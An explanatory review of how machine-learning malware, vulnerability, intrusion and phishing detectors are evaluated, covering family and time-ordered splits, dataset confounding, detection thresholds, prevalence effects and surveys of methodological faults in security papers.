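Dambra and colleagues chose which families to hold out by size rather than difficulty. They collected Windows malware that users submitted to VirusTotal between August 2021 and March 2022, and trained on 67,000 files from the 670 families with at least 100 usable files. They set aside 18,000 files from 1,500 smaller families to test on unseen families. For a second test, they gathered 16,500 files for which the labelling tool could not find a family name.

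Dambra and colleagues used three random forest detectors. The first used static features, which come from reading the file. The second used dynamic features, which come from running the file on an isolated computer and recording what it does. The third used both. The two extra test sets contain only malware, so accuracy on them is the same as recall.

| Features | Recall, known families | Recall, unseen families | Recall, no family name |
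|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.967 | 0.815 | 0.943 |
| Dynamic | 0.920 | 0.898 | 0.805 |
| Both | 0.991 | 0.908 | 0.985 |

The static detector missed 3.3% of the malware from known families and 18.5% from unseen ones. Dambra and colleagues explain that it relies heavily on byte sequences that work like signatures of particular families. Behaviour is more useful for detecting unseen families, presumably because new malware still has to do many of the same things to a computer. The known-family figures come from cross-validation and are averages across types of malware. In the paper's overall scores, which also take harmless files into account, recall is 0.957, 0.892 and 0.934. By those figures the dynamic detector lost nothing on unseen families, so the static detector is the only one with a large loss on either measure.

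Files without a family name may be variants of old malware that antivirus products gave a generic label, which would explain why the static detector did almost as well on them as on known families. The 1,500 unseen families may also be old, because Dambra and colleagues set them aside for being small rather than for being recent. At least 20 antivirus products had flagged each file in both sets, so the tests leave out the malware that most products still miss. Neither set contains harmless files, so the tests also don't measure false alarms.

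Dambra and colleagues trained a second group of detectors on the same 670 families, but with very uneven numbers of files, so that most families had five or fewer. On unseen families, the static detector's recall was 0.653, compared with 0.815 for the one trained on equal numbers of files per family. Cross-validation didn't reveal this weakness, since the detector's accuracy there was 0.960, about the same as before. They attribute the difference in recall to families with too few examples. But the uneven training set also had more than three harmless files for every malicious one, while the even set had equal numbers of each. A shortage of malware in training can lower recall by itself, as it did for MaMaDroid, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

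### New families or changes in old ones?

When an ageing detector loses recall, the malware it misses may come from new families or from new versions of old ones. In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) tried to find out which was responsible. Their dataset extends that of the original TESSERACT study and contains Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained a linear classifier on the first six months of data, using Drebin's features. To keep the analysis manageable, they studied only the five largest of the 177 malware families.

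For each month after the training period, Chow and colleagues trained a second classifier on the original data plus half of that month's apps, then tested both classifiers on the other half. When the gap between the two suddenly widened, they checked which families the second classifier caught and the original missed. In month 25, the difference came from Airpush, a family already in the original training data. In months 31 and 52, it came from both Airpush and Dnotua, a newer family that had not existed in the training period. They conclude that these two families account for most of the original classifier's decline in performance.

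A test of this conclusion added six months of Dnotua samples to the original training data. Performance improved considerably, but some drops remained. New harmless apps made little difference, since a classifier given only the current month's malware did about as well as one also given that month's harmless apps.

Chow and colleagues also trained a classifier on each family alone, using the first six months in which the family was common. This table gives each classifier's recall, in percent, on apps from the remaining months.

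| Trained on | Dowgin | Dnotua | Kuguo | Airpush | Revmob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dowgin | 84.0 | 1.1 | 93.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Dnotua | 54.1 | 98.7 | 41.1 | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| Kuguo | 61.2 | 1.2 | 36.8 | 19.0 | 7.1 |
| Airpush | 2.9 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 51.4 | 3.0 |
| Revmob | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 100.0 |

The Revmob family hardly changed, and a classifier trained on early samples caught all the later ones. Training on early Airpush samples caught only about half of the later ones, because the features that identified the family had changed by then. Dnotua was unlike the other four families, and a classifier trained on any of them caught almost none of it.

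A classifier trained on early Kuguo samples caught 37% of later Kuguo samples, while one trained on Dowgin, a different family, caught 94% of them. A classifier can therefore recognise malware from a family it wasn't trained on and miss malware from the family it was. Keeping Kuguo out of training but leaving Dowgin in would barely test the classifier on anything new.

So both kinds of change contributed, though Chow and colleagues don't give a percentage for each. The balance could well differ on other datasets, since *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors perform very differently on two Android datasets from the same period.

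Change within families may harm classifiers that name the family more than those that only separate malware from harmless files. *FARM* (2026) reports that a family classifier correctly named 81.4% of changed samples from families it knew, though results were much worse for some families than others. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), measures of drift tracked changes in accuracy more closely when a classifier separated two families than when it separated one family from harmless files. The paper suggests that this is because harmless files stay fairly stable and mask changes within the family.

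### How much incoming malware is from new families?

A family split makes every malicious test file come from an unseen family, which is too harsh if old families keep circulating, as they often do. Of the files in Dambra and colleagues' main dataset, 37.8% had first reached VirusTotal more than a year earlier. *PhantomCall* (2026) compares a detector's training data from 2024 with malware from 2025 used to test an evasion method. Between 72% and 74% of the 2025 families were already in the training data, and they supplied 95% to 97% of the files that had a family label.

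Suppose u is the share of incoming malware from unseen families, as in the toy example of ten families. Then

recall in use = (1 − u) × recall on known families + u × recall on unseen families

The static detector's recall is 0.967 on known families and 0.815 on new ones, so with a u of 0.05 its recall in use is 0.959, less than one point below the figure for known families. The true u may be higher, because 14% of the 2025 files had no family label and a new family often has no name yet. If all of those files came from new families, u would be about 0.18 and recall 0.94. The calculation combines two unrelated datasets, so it only illustrates how small the effect can be when new families are rare. A single new family that spreads widely, such as Dnotua, can raise u sharply within a few months.

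A family split can also be too lenient, because files may be mislabelled, some families are related, as Zeus and Citadel are, and the split ignores dates. In the Android data, a family split could train on Dnotua and test on Dowgin, and a detector trained on Dnotua alone has a recall of 54% on Dowgin. Nobody could have trained a detector on Dnotua in 2014, when Dowgin was already in circulation. Keeping families apart also does not remove source confounding. Patel and colleagues took malicious and harmless files from different collections, and any trace of the collection would help a detector just as much with unseen families as with known ones.

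A time-ordered split avoids training on future files and takes u from the data, but it gives a single score for old and new families combined. Researchers can separate them by keeping the date order and calculating recall once for test files from families in the training data and once for the rest. The first figure will include losses from changes like Airpush's, which a family split alone can't measure.

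## Can a score still mislead when dates are respected?

Scores can still vary a lot when the split is date-ordered and the share of malware is realistic. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2026) ran five detectors on two Android datasets that both meet the conditions Pendlebury and colleagues set. The datasets cover the same years, yet all five detectors did clearly better on one of them. The paper, a revised version of *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, investigates why.

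### Two datasets from the same years

The two datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, are named after the papers that introduced them. APIGraph has 241,611 apps from 2014 to 2018. Transcendent has 259,230 apps and matches the extended study by Pendlebury and colleagues in both size and years covered.

The detectors include Drebin and DeepDrebin. MalScan measures how central certain sensitive functions are in an app's network of calls. RAMDA is a neural network that concentrates on permissions and sensitive functions. HCC, the most recent, uses family labels during training to learn which malicious apps belong together. When trained on data from 2014 and tested on data from 2015, each detector had an AUT between 0.21 and 0.23 higher on APIGraph than on Transcendent. HCC, for instance, had 0.86 on APIGraph and 0.65 on Transcendent. The gap is nearly the same for very different detectors, which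 suggests that it comes from the data.

The people who built the two datasets had made different choices:

| | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| Date used for each app | First submission to VirusTotal | Compilation of the code |
| Antivirus detections needed to count as malware | 15 | 4 |
| Harmless apps found on Google Play | 99.99% | 95% |
| Malicious apps found on Google Play | 10% | 49% |

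To compare the malware without relying on any detector, Chow and colleagues defined a measure called family overlap. For a test set D and a training set D_ref, both containing only malware:

Φ(D, D_ref) = (number of apps in D whose family also occurs in D_ref) / (number of apps in D)

If 700 of 1,000 malicious test apps come from families in the training data, the overlap is 0.7, regardless of how many families those apps belong to. Overlap equals 1 − u, where u is the share of incoming malware from unseen families. With 2014 as the training year, overlap in the Transcendent dataset fell steadily up to 2018 as new families replaced old ones, but it showed no clear trend in APIGraph. So a detector trained on 2014 data was tested on a different population of malware in each dataset, although the dates were the same. The measure depends on family names from a labelling tool, and it counts a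 family as known even if its members have changed a great deal, as Airpush's have.

### The choice of date

Pendlebury and colleagues dated apps by the date their code was compiled. Malware authors can alter that date, and Android development kits released after 2016 remove it by default. It also stays the same when someone republishes an old app.

Chow and colleagues repeated Transcendent's sampling procedure in May 2025. They drew three datasets from the whole of AndroZoo and three from only the apps it already held in 2019. Both sets covered the same compilation dates, but the datasets from the full archive had higher family overlap in 2017 and 2018. AndroZoo had kept adding apps with old compilation dates after 2019. Two teams that follow the same procedure in different years will therefore get different malware.

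A store records when a developer uploaded an app, VirusTotal records when somebody first submitted it, and AndroZoo records when its software collected it. Chow and colleagues took 430,000 apps published on Google Play between 2021 and 2023 and checked whether VirusTotal's and AndroZoo's dates could stand in for the store's. They scored each month from 0, if the store and the archive had no new apps in common, to 1, if their new apps were the same. For malware, the yearly averages were 0.58 to 0.71 for AndroZoo but only 0.14 to 0.23 for VirusTotal. A simple delay doesn't explain the mismatch, because VirusTotal's dates for malware from 2023 matched the store's no better than random dates did, even after a procedure that shifts and stretches one timeline to fit the other.

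They conclude that anyone modelling a store must use its upload dates. Other researchers disagree about the alternatives. Tegegn and Rubin (2026), in *The Illusion of Success*, kept compilation dates because earlier work had found them more reliable than VirusTotal's, as long as they fall within realistic bounds. *Self-Supervised Learning for Android Malware Detection on a Time-Stamped Dataset* (2026) defends VirusTotal's dates, reporting that in any year at most 0.02% of apps called an Android function introduced after the app's VirusTotal date. But that check can only catch dates that are too early. An app that reached VirusTotal two years after its release would pass, and late submissions are a large part of why VirusTotal's dates are a poor guide to when apps entered the store.

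The evidence on dates is about which apps end up in a dataset and which month they are placed in, so it doesn't show how much a wrong date changes F1.

### Lucky years and the averaged AUT

Researchers usually pick one year for training and test on what follows. Chow and colleagues call the effect of that choice temporal luck. They trained each detector on one year of Transcendent, tested it on the next, and repeated this for every pair of neighbouring years:

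| Detector | 2014, then 2015 | 2015, then 2016 | 2016, then 2017 | 2017, then 2018 | Mean AUT | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.11 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| RAMDA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| HCC | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

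Three detectors each rank first in at least one year. MalScan ranks last in two of the four years and first in another, so a researcher could make it look good just by starting in 2017.

Their remedy is the averaged AUT, or A-AUT, which consists of the mean and standard deviation in the last two columns. If K is the number of training windows and AUT_c is the score of the detector trained on window c, then

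μ_AUT = (1/K) × Σ_{c=1}^{K} AUT_c

and σ_AUT is the standard deviation of the same K scores. For Drebin, the mean is (0.69 + 0.67 + 0.79 + 0.64) / 4 = 0.70. DeepDrebin's mean is almost the same, but its standard deviation is nearly twice as large. A company that can't know which kind of year is coming may prefer Drebin for that reason.

Chow and colleagues call HCC the best detector overall on both datasets, but the evidence on Transcendent is weak. HCC's mean is only 0.01 above Drebin's, and each beat the other in two of the four years. The standard deviation can't show which detector is better, because it mostly reflects how hard each year was for all the detectors. The difference between two detectors within each year is more informative, which is a good reason to publish the yearly figures along with the average.

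A-AUT also shares AUT's weakness of giving every period the same weight, however few apps it contains. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Windows malware detectors, gives an example in which F1 is 0 in a period with two samples and 0.8 in the next, which has 100. The area measure gives 0.4, while weighting by the number of samples gives 0.78. The drawback of weighting is that it favours the months in which an archive happened to collect the most samples.

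Tegegn and Rubin found that the period had an even larger effect in different data. They collected 115,558 apps from 2011 to 2023, taking both the harmless and the malicious ones from Google Play, and divided them into ten overlapping splits, each with two years for training and two for testing. In tests with equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps, the average F1 of six detectors ranged from 65.1% to 93.5% across splits. Within most splits, the standard deviation of the detectors' scores was below five points, so the choice of years affected scores far more than the choice of detector. Each detector ranked first on some measure in at least one split.

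### Swapping the markets

Nearly all of APIGraph's harmless apps come from Google Play, while 82% of its malware comes from VirusShare, a repository of malicious files. Arp and colleagues had already shown that a detector can exploit such a difference. Chow and colleagues changed which market each class came from to test how much a detector can exploit it.

The experiment used 15,000 harmless and 15,000 malicious apps from Google Play, and the same number of each from all the other markets in AndroZoo combined. Each training set had 10,000 apps of each class, and each test set had 4,500 harmless apps and 500 malicious ones. The experiment ignored dates, so all the scores are probably higher than a date-ordered test would give. The table shows F1 averaged over five runs.

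| Training data | Test data | Drebin | DeepDrebin | MalScan | RAMDA | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play only | Google Play only | 0.776 | 0.788 | 0.841 | 0.524 | 0.813 |
| Other markets only | Other markets only | 0.658 | 0.699 | 0.614 | 0.514 | 0.782 |
| Google Play only | Other markets only | 0.265 | 0.247 | 0.298 | 0.227 | 0.261 |
| Other markets only | Google Play only | 0.415 | 0.290 | 0.416 | 0.262 | 0.348 |
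| Harmless from Google Play, malware from other markets | Same pairing | 0.899 | 0.904 | 0.814 | 0.844 | 0.936 |
| Harmless from Google Play, malware from other markets | Reversed pairing | 0.082 | 0.067 | 0.080 | 0.061 | 0.076 |

HCC's F1 score falls from 0.936 to 0.076 when the test is reversed, with harmless apps from other markets and malicious ones from Google Play. Flagging every app in the reversed test would score higher, at 0.18. HCC's two scores are close to those of a detector that flags every app from outside Google Play, which would score 1 on the original test and 0 on the reversed one.

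A very low F1 can have other causes, since a detector that flags almost nothing also scores near zero. But unfamiliar markets can't explain the reversed test result, because HCC had trained on apps from both groups. The malware wasn't too difficult either. When HCC trained on both classes from both groups in equal numbers, it scored 0.799 on Google Play and 0.781 on the other markets, so it can learn to recognise malware from either group when the market doesn't predict the label. When HCC trained on the opposite pairing, its score again fell, from 0.910 on matching test data to 0.107 after the swap.

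The 0.076 score isn't a forecast, because no company will see the markets swap places overnight. It is more useful to compare the matching pairing with tests on a single market. The market clue added 0.12 to 0.15 to HCC's score and more than 0.3 to RAMDA's. MalScan gained nothing over its Google Play score and went from best of the five on Google Play to worst in the confounded test, so here too the flawed test changes the ranking as well as the scores.

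The clue can be something less obvious than a web address, such as file size. Tegegn and Rubin also built a dataset with malware from VirusShare and harmless apps from AndroZoo. The harmless apps averaged 17.5 megabytes and the malware 7.3. Ranking the apps by size alone gave an average precision of 72.3%. When both classes came from Google Play, it gave 51.6%, and guessing would give about 50%.

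In the same experiments, the confounded data also hid drift. Average recall fell by 12.9 percentage points from the first test year to the second when both classes came from Google Play, but by only 2.2 points when the malware came from VirusShare. Features that reveal an app's source don't change over time as malware does, so a detector that relies on them looks stable. This may partly explain why detectors kept performing so well on APIGraph, although Chow and colleagues don't measure how much each factor contributes to the gap between the two datasets. Transcendent has the problem too, since 38% of its malware but only 3% of its harmless apps appear on Anzhi, a Chinese app market.

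Taking malicious and benign apps from the same market doesn't remove every shortcut. Tegegn and Rubin built a deliberately naive detector that uses only the names of the software packages in an app, not what the code does. Its F1 was on average about five points below that of Drebin, the best of the six real detectors, and in one Google Play split it scored higher than all six. A package name is sometimes a valid clue, because it can identify a bundled malicious library, but a malware author can easily change it.

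### How many antivirus votes make an app malicious?

APIGraph counts an app as malware if at least 15 antivirus products flag it, and Transcendent does if at least four do. Chow and colleagues expected the higher threshold to select malware that is easier to detect. They sampled AndroZoo again with both thresholds and found that the choice of threshold made almost no difference to family overlap.

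The detection threshold did change where the malware came from. Apps with many detections are more likely to come from a few sources, particularly VirusShare, so a high threshold can create an unintended market mismatch. It also discards most of the candidates. A threshold of four keeps 44% of the malware in AndroZoo, and a threshold of 15 keeps 14%.

A lower threshold excludes fewer of the borderline apps that a deployed detector will have to classify, but it mislabels more harmless apps as malicious. The first version of the paper recommended a threshold of four detections, citing work by Miller and colleagues on noisy labels. The revised version recommends two. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark with 858,859 apps, uses a threshold of four, Tegegn and Rubin use five, and *Self-Supervised Learning for Android Malware Detection on a Time-Stamped Dataset* uses 15.

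A threshold of four detections is stricter for an old scan than for a recent one, because antivirus products often miss new malware at first. *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark with more than a million apps, takes its detection counts from AndroZoo's records. Tegegn and Rubin instead requested new reports in January 2025, warning that most of AndroZoo's counts are out of date because they come from scans made when the apps entered the archive.

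### How many apps are enough?

None of the datasets that Chow and colleagues surveyed came with a reason for its size. They started from the standard formula for how many items a random sample needs in order to estimate a share of the population:

n = z² × p(1 − p) / δ²

Here δ is the margin of error, z depends on the confidence level, and p = 0.5 is the worst case. With a margin of 1.5 percentage points and 99% confidence, n is about 7,400, or slightly less after a correction for the size of the archive. A sample of that size spread over five years would contain only about 12 malicious apps a month. The formula is therefore applied to each month separately, with the share of malware fixed at 10%. For 2014 to 2018 this gives 389,920 apps, with an average of 650 malicious ones a month. APIGraph has 373 a month and Transcendent 439, both fewer than the formula requires.

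The formula gives the sample size needed to estimate a proportion, such as the share of apps that request a certain permission. It doesn't give the number of apps a detector needs for training or the precision with which a test measures F1. If a detector's true recall is 0.70, a month with 439 malicious apps measures it to within about 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence, and a month with 650 improves this only slightly, to 3.5. Random error of this size is too small to explain a difference of more than 0.2 between two datasets. With 61 malicious apps a month, the number the formula gives when applied to whole years, the margin is 11.5 points, and a monthly curve would be mostly noise. More training data doesn't guarantee a better result either. In Tegegn and Rubin's study, the split with the most training apps had the lowest recall.

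### A new dataset and a survey of 42 old ones

Chow and colleagues applied their recommendations to 159,839 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023. HCC had an average AUT of 0.59, MalScan 0.57, Drebin 0.53, DeepDrebin 0.47 and RAMDA 0.30. HCC averaged 0.90 on APIGraph, but both the years and the method differ, so the difference doesn't measure inflation. Three years of data also allow only two training windows, and MalScan beat HCC in one of them.

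That dataset used a threshold of four detections. The version they released, Hypercube, uses two. *More Is Never Less* (2026), a study of attacks on malware detectors, chose Hypercube as the least biased public dataset its authors knew of. The study used an extended release that runs to 2024 and has 224,965 apps.

Chow and colleagues surveyed 527 papers and found 42 Android malware datasets. They report that 95% of these datasets violate three or more of the five recommendations. The search began with papers from four leading security conferences and the top 100 results on Google Scholar, so it favoured prominent work, and obscure papers don't explain the high figure.

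The 95% figure depends on strict criteria. A dataset fails on the threshold if it requires more than two detections, although the same researchers had recommended four a year earlier. It fails on temporal luck if the paper that introduced it didn't test several training periods, which is a fault in the paper's experiments rather than in the apps. The survey shows that hardly anyone had controlled for these factors, but it didn't measure how many published scores are too high, or by how much.

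### Which recommendations depend on the deployment?

Almost any claim that one detector is better than another is worth testing over several periods, because a good result in a single year may be luck, wherever the detector is deployed. The case for keeping an app's market from revealing its label is nearly as strong, but markets do differ in their share of malware. In AndroZoo as a whole, 95% of harmless apps but only 30% of malicious ones appear on Google Play. An app's origin is therefore useful evidence for a company that protects phones whose owners install apps from many stores. A detector that relied on origin would still miss malware on Google Play, and a combined score could hide that. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting a separate result for each market, which would reveal the weakness whether or not origin is useful evidence in deployment.

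The right date depends on where the detector will be used. A store that scans new uploads needs upload dates, because it must also catch old malicious apps that are uploaded today. Industry partners told Chow and colleagues that they still see malware circulating years after it first appeared. Compilation dates are better for studying how malware authors change their methods, provided the dates are genuine. An antivirus company that receives files from its customers would ideally use the dates it received them, which no public archive has. The right detection threshold also depends on which borderline apps the company wants to block.

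The realistic share of malware also depends on where a classifier is deployed. Chow and colleagues used 10%, following Pendlebury and colleagues, but acknowledge that this figure averages various sources from 2019 and may be out of date. Tegegn and Rubin mention that less than 1% of 2.5 million apps on Google Play were malicious. Their six detectors had an average recall of 73.9% and an average false positive rate of 8.9% on Google Play apps. At those rates, about 48% of flagged apps would be malicious if malware made up 10% of all apps, but only about 8% if it made up 1%.

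## How common are these faults in other security research?

Chow and colleagues' survey of 42 datasets covers only Android malware. In 2022, Arp, Quiring and colleagues reviewed a wider range of security research in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. The 2024 article by Arp and colleagues that reported the play.google.com clue is a shorter version of the same study.

### Thirty papers from four conferences

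The researchers went through ten years of papers from the four leading security conferences and chose 30 that relied heavily on machine learning. The topics included malware, network intrusion, flaws in source code and online scams. Two reviewers read each paper independently and then discussed it with a third. If they still disagreed, the paper got the more favourable rating. The table lists the ten faults the reviewers looked for and the share of papers in which each was fully present.

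| Fault | What goes wrong | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data don't represent what the classifier will meet in use | 60% |
| Data snooping | Training draws on information that wouldn't be available in practice | 57% |
| Laboratory-only evaluation | Nobody tests the system in a realistic setting or discusses its practical limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate measures | The scores don't suit the task, for example because they hide false alarms | 33% |
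| Spurious correlations | The classifier learns a shortcut unrelated to security | 20% |
| Inappropriate baseline | The comparison leaves out simpler or competing methods | 20% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The evaluation ignores attacks on the classifier itself | 17% |
| Label inaccuracy | Many labels are wrong or unstable | 10% |
| Biased parameters | Researchers tune settings or thresholds on the test data | 10% |
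| Base-rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are | 10% |

Including papers in which a fault was only partly present, 90% had sampling bias and 73% had data snooping. All 30 papers had at least three faults. They included some of the reviewers' own, among them Drebin and TESSERACT, which is itself about fair testing.

The 57% for data snooping covers papers in which researchers ignored dates, chose features using the test data, or removed difficult items in a way that a deployed system couldn't. The 20% for spurious correlations is probably too low, because reviewers often couldn't tell whether a classifier used a shortcut when its developers hadn't tried to explain its decisions. With only 30 papers, the margin of error on the 57% would be about 18 percentage points either way, even if the sample had been random.

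Arp and colleagues also sent a survey to 135 researchers whose papers they had reviewed. The 49 who replied had worked on 13 of the papers. All 49 accepted that their paper might have at least one of the faults, and they named 2.8 on average.

### How much the faults changed results

To find out how much such faults matter, the researchers repeated experiments in four areas. In the Android experiment, replacing malware from Chinese stores with malware from Google's store lowered Drebin's recall by 12 percentage points. The recall of a second detector, which uses sequences of machine instructions, fell from 0.883 to 0.734. Drebin's accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.980, because there were ten harmless apps for every malicious one, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden most of the problem.

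Another experiment tested programs that identify who wrote a piece of source code, using data from a contest in which 204 people each solved the same eight problems. Many contestants pasted a personal template into every solution, including parts they never used. When the researchers removed unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%. When they removed it from the training files as well, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original. The classifiers had relied heavily on the templates but could learn to recognise authors without them, so a large drop after removing a shortcut doesn't show that a classifier has nothing else to learn from.

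The third experiment used VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for flaws in source code. It had the lower AUC of the two detectors compared earlier. Its training data contained accidental clues. Of 116 memory buffers with a size of 32, for example, 115 were in code labelled safe. The network gave a lot of weight to numbers that often stood for buffer sizes, and to brackets and commas.

For network intrusion, the researchers examined Kitsune, a detector built from several neural networks, on a recording of an attack by the Mirai malware. All harmless traffic appeared to stop when the attack began. A simple rule that counted packets in each ten-second window caught 99.6% of the malicious packets at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 88.2% for Kitsune. The rule probably wouldn't work on a real network, where an attack would be a tiny part of the traffic.

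### Vulnerable code from unfamiliar projects

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit. To train classifiers to find vulnerable functions, researchers usually collect security fixes and label the old version of each changed function as vulnerable. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that in BigVul, a widely used dataset built this way, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions were exact copies of training functions. The labels were also poor, because a fix often also changes harmless functions. In an earlier manual check, only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable really were.

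PrimeVul, a newer dataset than BigVul, has more careful labels, no exact copies and a time-ordered split. StarCoder2, a language model for code, had an F1 of 0.68 when trained and tested on BigVul and 0.18 when trained and tested on PrimeVul. Its F1 was 0.03 when trained on BigVul and tested on PrimeVul, but that score also reflects the faults in BigVul's training data.

Only 2.7% of PrimeVul's test functions are vulnerable, which lowers F1. But this can't explain the whole drop, because recall at a false positive rate of at most 0.5% also fell, from 31% to 10%. The rest may come from the dates, the copies, the labels or harder examples, which all changed together. *VulValidate* (2026), an audit of several datasets, corrected 43% of BigVul's "vulnerable" labels but confirmed 92% of PrimeVul's.

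*JavaVulBench* (Szolnoki and Antal, 2026) isolated the effect of the split better by using one dataset throughout, with 30,637 Java functions from more than 700 software projects. It trained four language models for code and tested them under a random split and three stricter ones. The first stricter split kept whole projects out of training, which makes it group-disjoint. The second used vulnerabilities published before 2023 for training and those from July 2023 onwards for testing. The third kept whole types of vulnerability out of training. The table gives F1 scores.

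| Split | UniXcoder | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.446 | 0.422 | 0.343 | 0.341 |
| New projects | 0.298 | 0.000 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Later dates | 0.171 | 0.000 | 0.097 | 0.335 |
| New types | 0.345 | 0.118 | 0.159 | – |

CodeBERT's scores of zero overstate the problem. The model flagged nothing at the default threshold, but on new projects it still ranked functions about as well as GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder did, so a developer could have recovered some of the loss by lowering the threshold. UniXcoder's F1 of 0.298 is little better than the 0.29 that flagging every function would give if the test set had the same share of vulnerable functions as the whole dataset, about 17%.

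All four models lost accuracy on new projects, but results on later vulnerabilities were less consistent. DeepSeek-Coder lost almost nothing, while UniXcoder lost more than half its score. The time-ordered test set was also nearly three times as large as the one with new projects, which left less data for training. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) proposes a cleaner comparison. Its test data include three groups that don't overlap: items from projects kept out of training, vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024, and items drawn at random. Researchers can therefore score the same trained classifier on each group.

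### Network traffic from the same recording

Intrusion detectors often classify flows, which are summaries of the traffic between two devices. Flows from the same recording tend to resemble each other, and a random split puts some in the training set and others in the test set. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares a random split with one that keeps all flows from a recording in the same set. The detector was LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and the traffic came from internet-connected devices such as cameras and household appliances. In the table, macro-F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, and all figures are percentages.

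| Features | Attack recall, random | Attack recall, separate recordings | Macro-F1, random | Macro-F1, separate recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5 | 80.6 | 88.0 | 88.4 |
| Without identifiers | 93.7 | 79.7 | 88.0 | 88.1 |
| Behaviour only | 94.5 | 89.3 | 88.7 | 92.6 |
| With timestamps | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.3 |

With all features, the random split raised recall by 13 points but hardly changed macro-F1. The detector caught more attacks in the random test but also raised more false alarms. With behavioural features, for instance, its precision on attacks was 73% under the random split and 87% with separate recordings. A researcher who compared only macro-F1 scores would conclude that the random split did no harm, or even that it was the harder test.

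As with malware families, keeping the training and test recordings separate didn't remove the confounding when the detector could use timestamps. The detector could tell from the time of a flow whether it was an attack, and this worked just as well on recordings it had never seen.

### Phishing pages at realistic rates

Phishing pages imitate legitimate websites to steal passwords or other information. Criminals often build them from ready-made kits, so the pages can be grouped by kit. Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) usually couldn't tell which kit a page came from. Their paper, *PhreshPhish*, used a time-ordered split and then removed test pages too similar to any training page. This prevents near-copies from inflating the score, but it may also remove familiar attacks that a deployed detector would still encounter.

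Their main experiment varied the share of phishing pages rather than the split. The best of their four detectors had a precision of 0.97 at a recall of 0.90 when 24% of the pages were phishing. Its precision fell to 0.54 at a prevalence of 1% and to 0.09 at 0.05%. The formula in the first section predicts this drop. With no change in the detector, a false positive rate of about 0.7% gives a precision of 0.97 at 24% prevalence and 0.55 at 1%. Many earlier studies used test sets that were half phishing.

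Dalton and colleagues also found a likely source of confounding in an older dataset. Phishing pages often disappear before researchers can save them, leaving an error message in their place. In that dataset, 47% of the items labelled phishing had titles such as "404 Not Found", compared with 15% of the harmless ones. A classifier could therefore improve its score by treating error pages as phishing.

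The new dataset may have a subtler version of this problem. To protect users' privacy, the researchers removed the query string (the part of a web address that can contain names or account numbers) from the addresses of harmless pages but not phishing pages. A classifier could therefore learn to treat a query string as a sign of phishing, and a time-ordered split wouldn't expose this.

### Has practice improved since 2022?

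Two later reviews show little sign of improvement, though neither repeats the 2022 review. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examined all 72 papers on language models and security that appeared at eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Each had at least one of nine faults. Papers discussed only 15.7% of the faults they contained, compared with 22% in the 2022 review. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 security papers on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and found an average of 5.8 of 11 possible faults per paper.

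These numbers can't establish a trend. The three reviews looked for different faults, and many of the 66 papers, which date from 2018 to 2025, came out before the 2022 review. The review teams also overlap. Arp, Quiring and Christian Wressnegger worked on both the 2022 review and *Chasing Shadows*, and Fabio Pierazzi worked on the 2022 review and the one on reinforcement learning.

Data leakage is the closest comparison. Evertz and colleagues found definite or probable leakage in 65% of the papers they reviewed, but more than half of those cases were only probable. In a typical probable case, the test data had been public before the language model's training ended, so the model might have seen them. The researchers tested for this by giving seven models the first half of 100 commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes) and 100 functions from PrimeVul. None of the models completed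 any of them correctly. That makes memorisation unlikely for this dataset, although a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it.

Leakage can make a large difference to results. The same researchers trained a model for finding vulnerabilities on three datasets and deliberately added part of the test set to the training data. Adding 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and adding more raised it further.

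### Why some faults are hard to avoid

Some of these faults are easy to correct. Researchers can choose thresholds without looking at the test data, and they can calculate precision at a realistic prevalence. The authors who answered the 2022 survey mostly agreed that poor measures and badly chosen parameters were easy to avoid. They were less sure about data snooping, and 44% neither agreed nor disagreed that it was easy to avoid.

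Representative data are hard to get. Arp and colleagues point out that there are few public sources of malware, that real attacks on networks are difficult to record, and that privacy and ethics can rule out tests on real users. Researchers therefore combine data from different sources or simulate attacks, and both can introduce shortcuts. Even a good public dataset becomes less useful with age, because researchers learn what works on it and use that knowledge in their next system.

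Sometimes the information needed for a stricter split isn't available. Phishing pages rarely come with the name of their kit, and many newer Android apps lack compilation dates. Vulnerabilities have more than one date, so researchers must choose which to use. Ding and colleagues used the date of the fix, while Szolnoki and Antal used the date of publication. Developers of commercial language models often don't disclose the training data, so outsiders can't check for overlap. Evertz and colleagues recommend testing such models on material that appeared after their training ended, so test sets must be replaced as new models come out.

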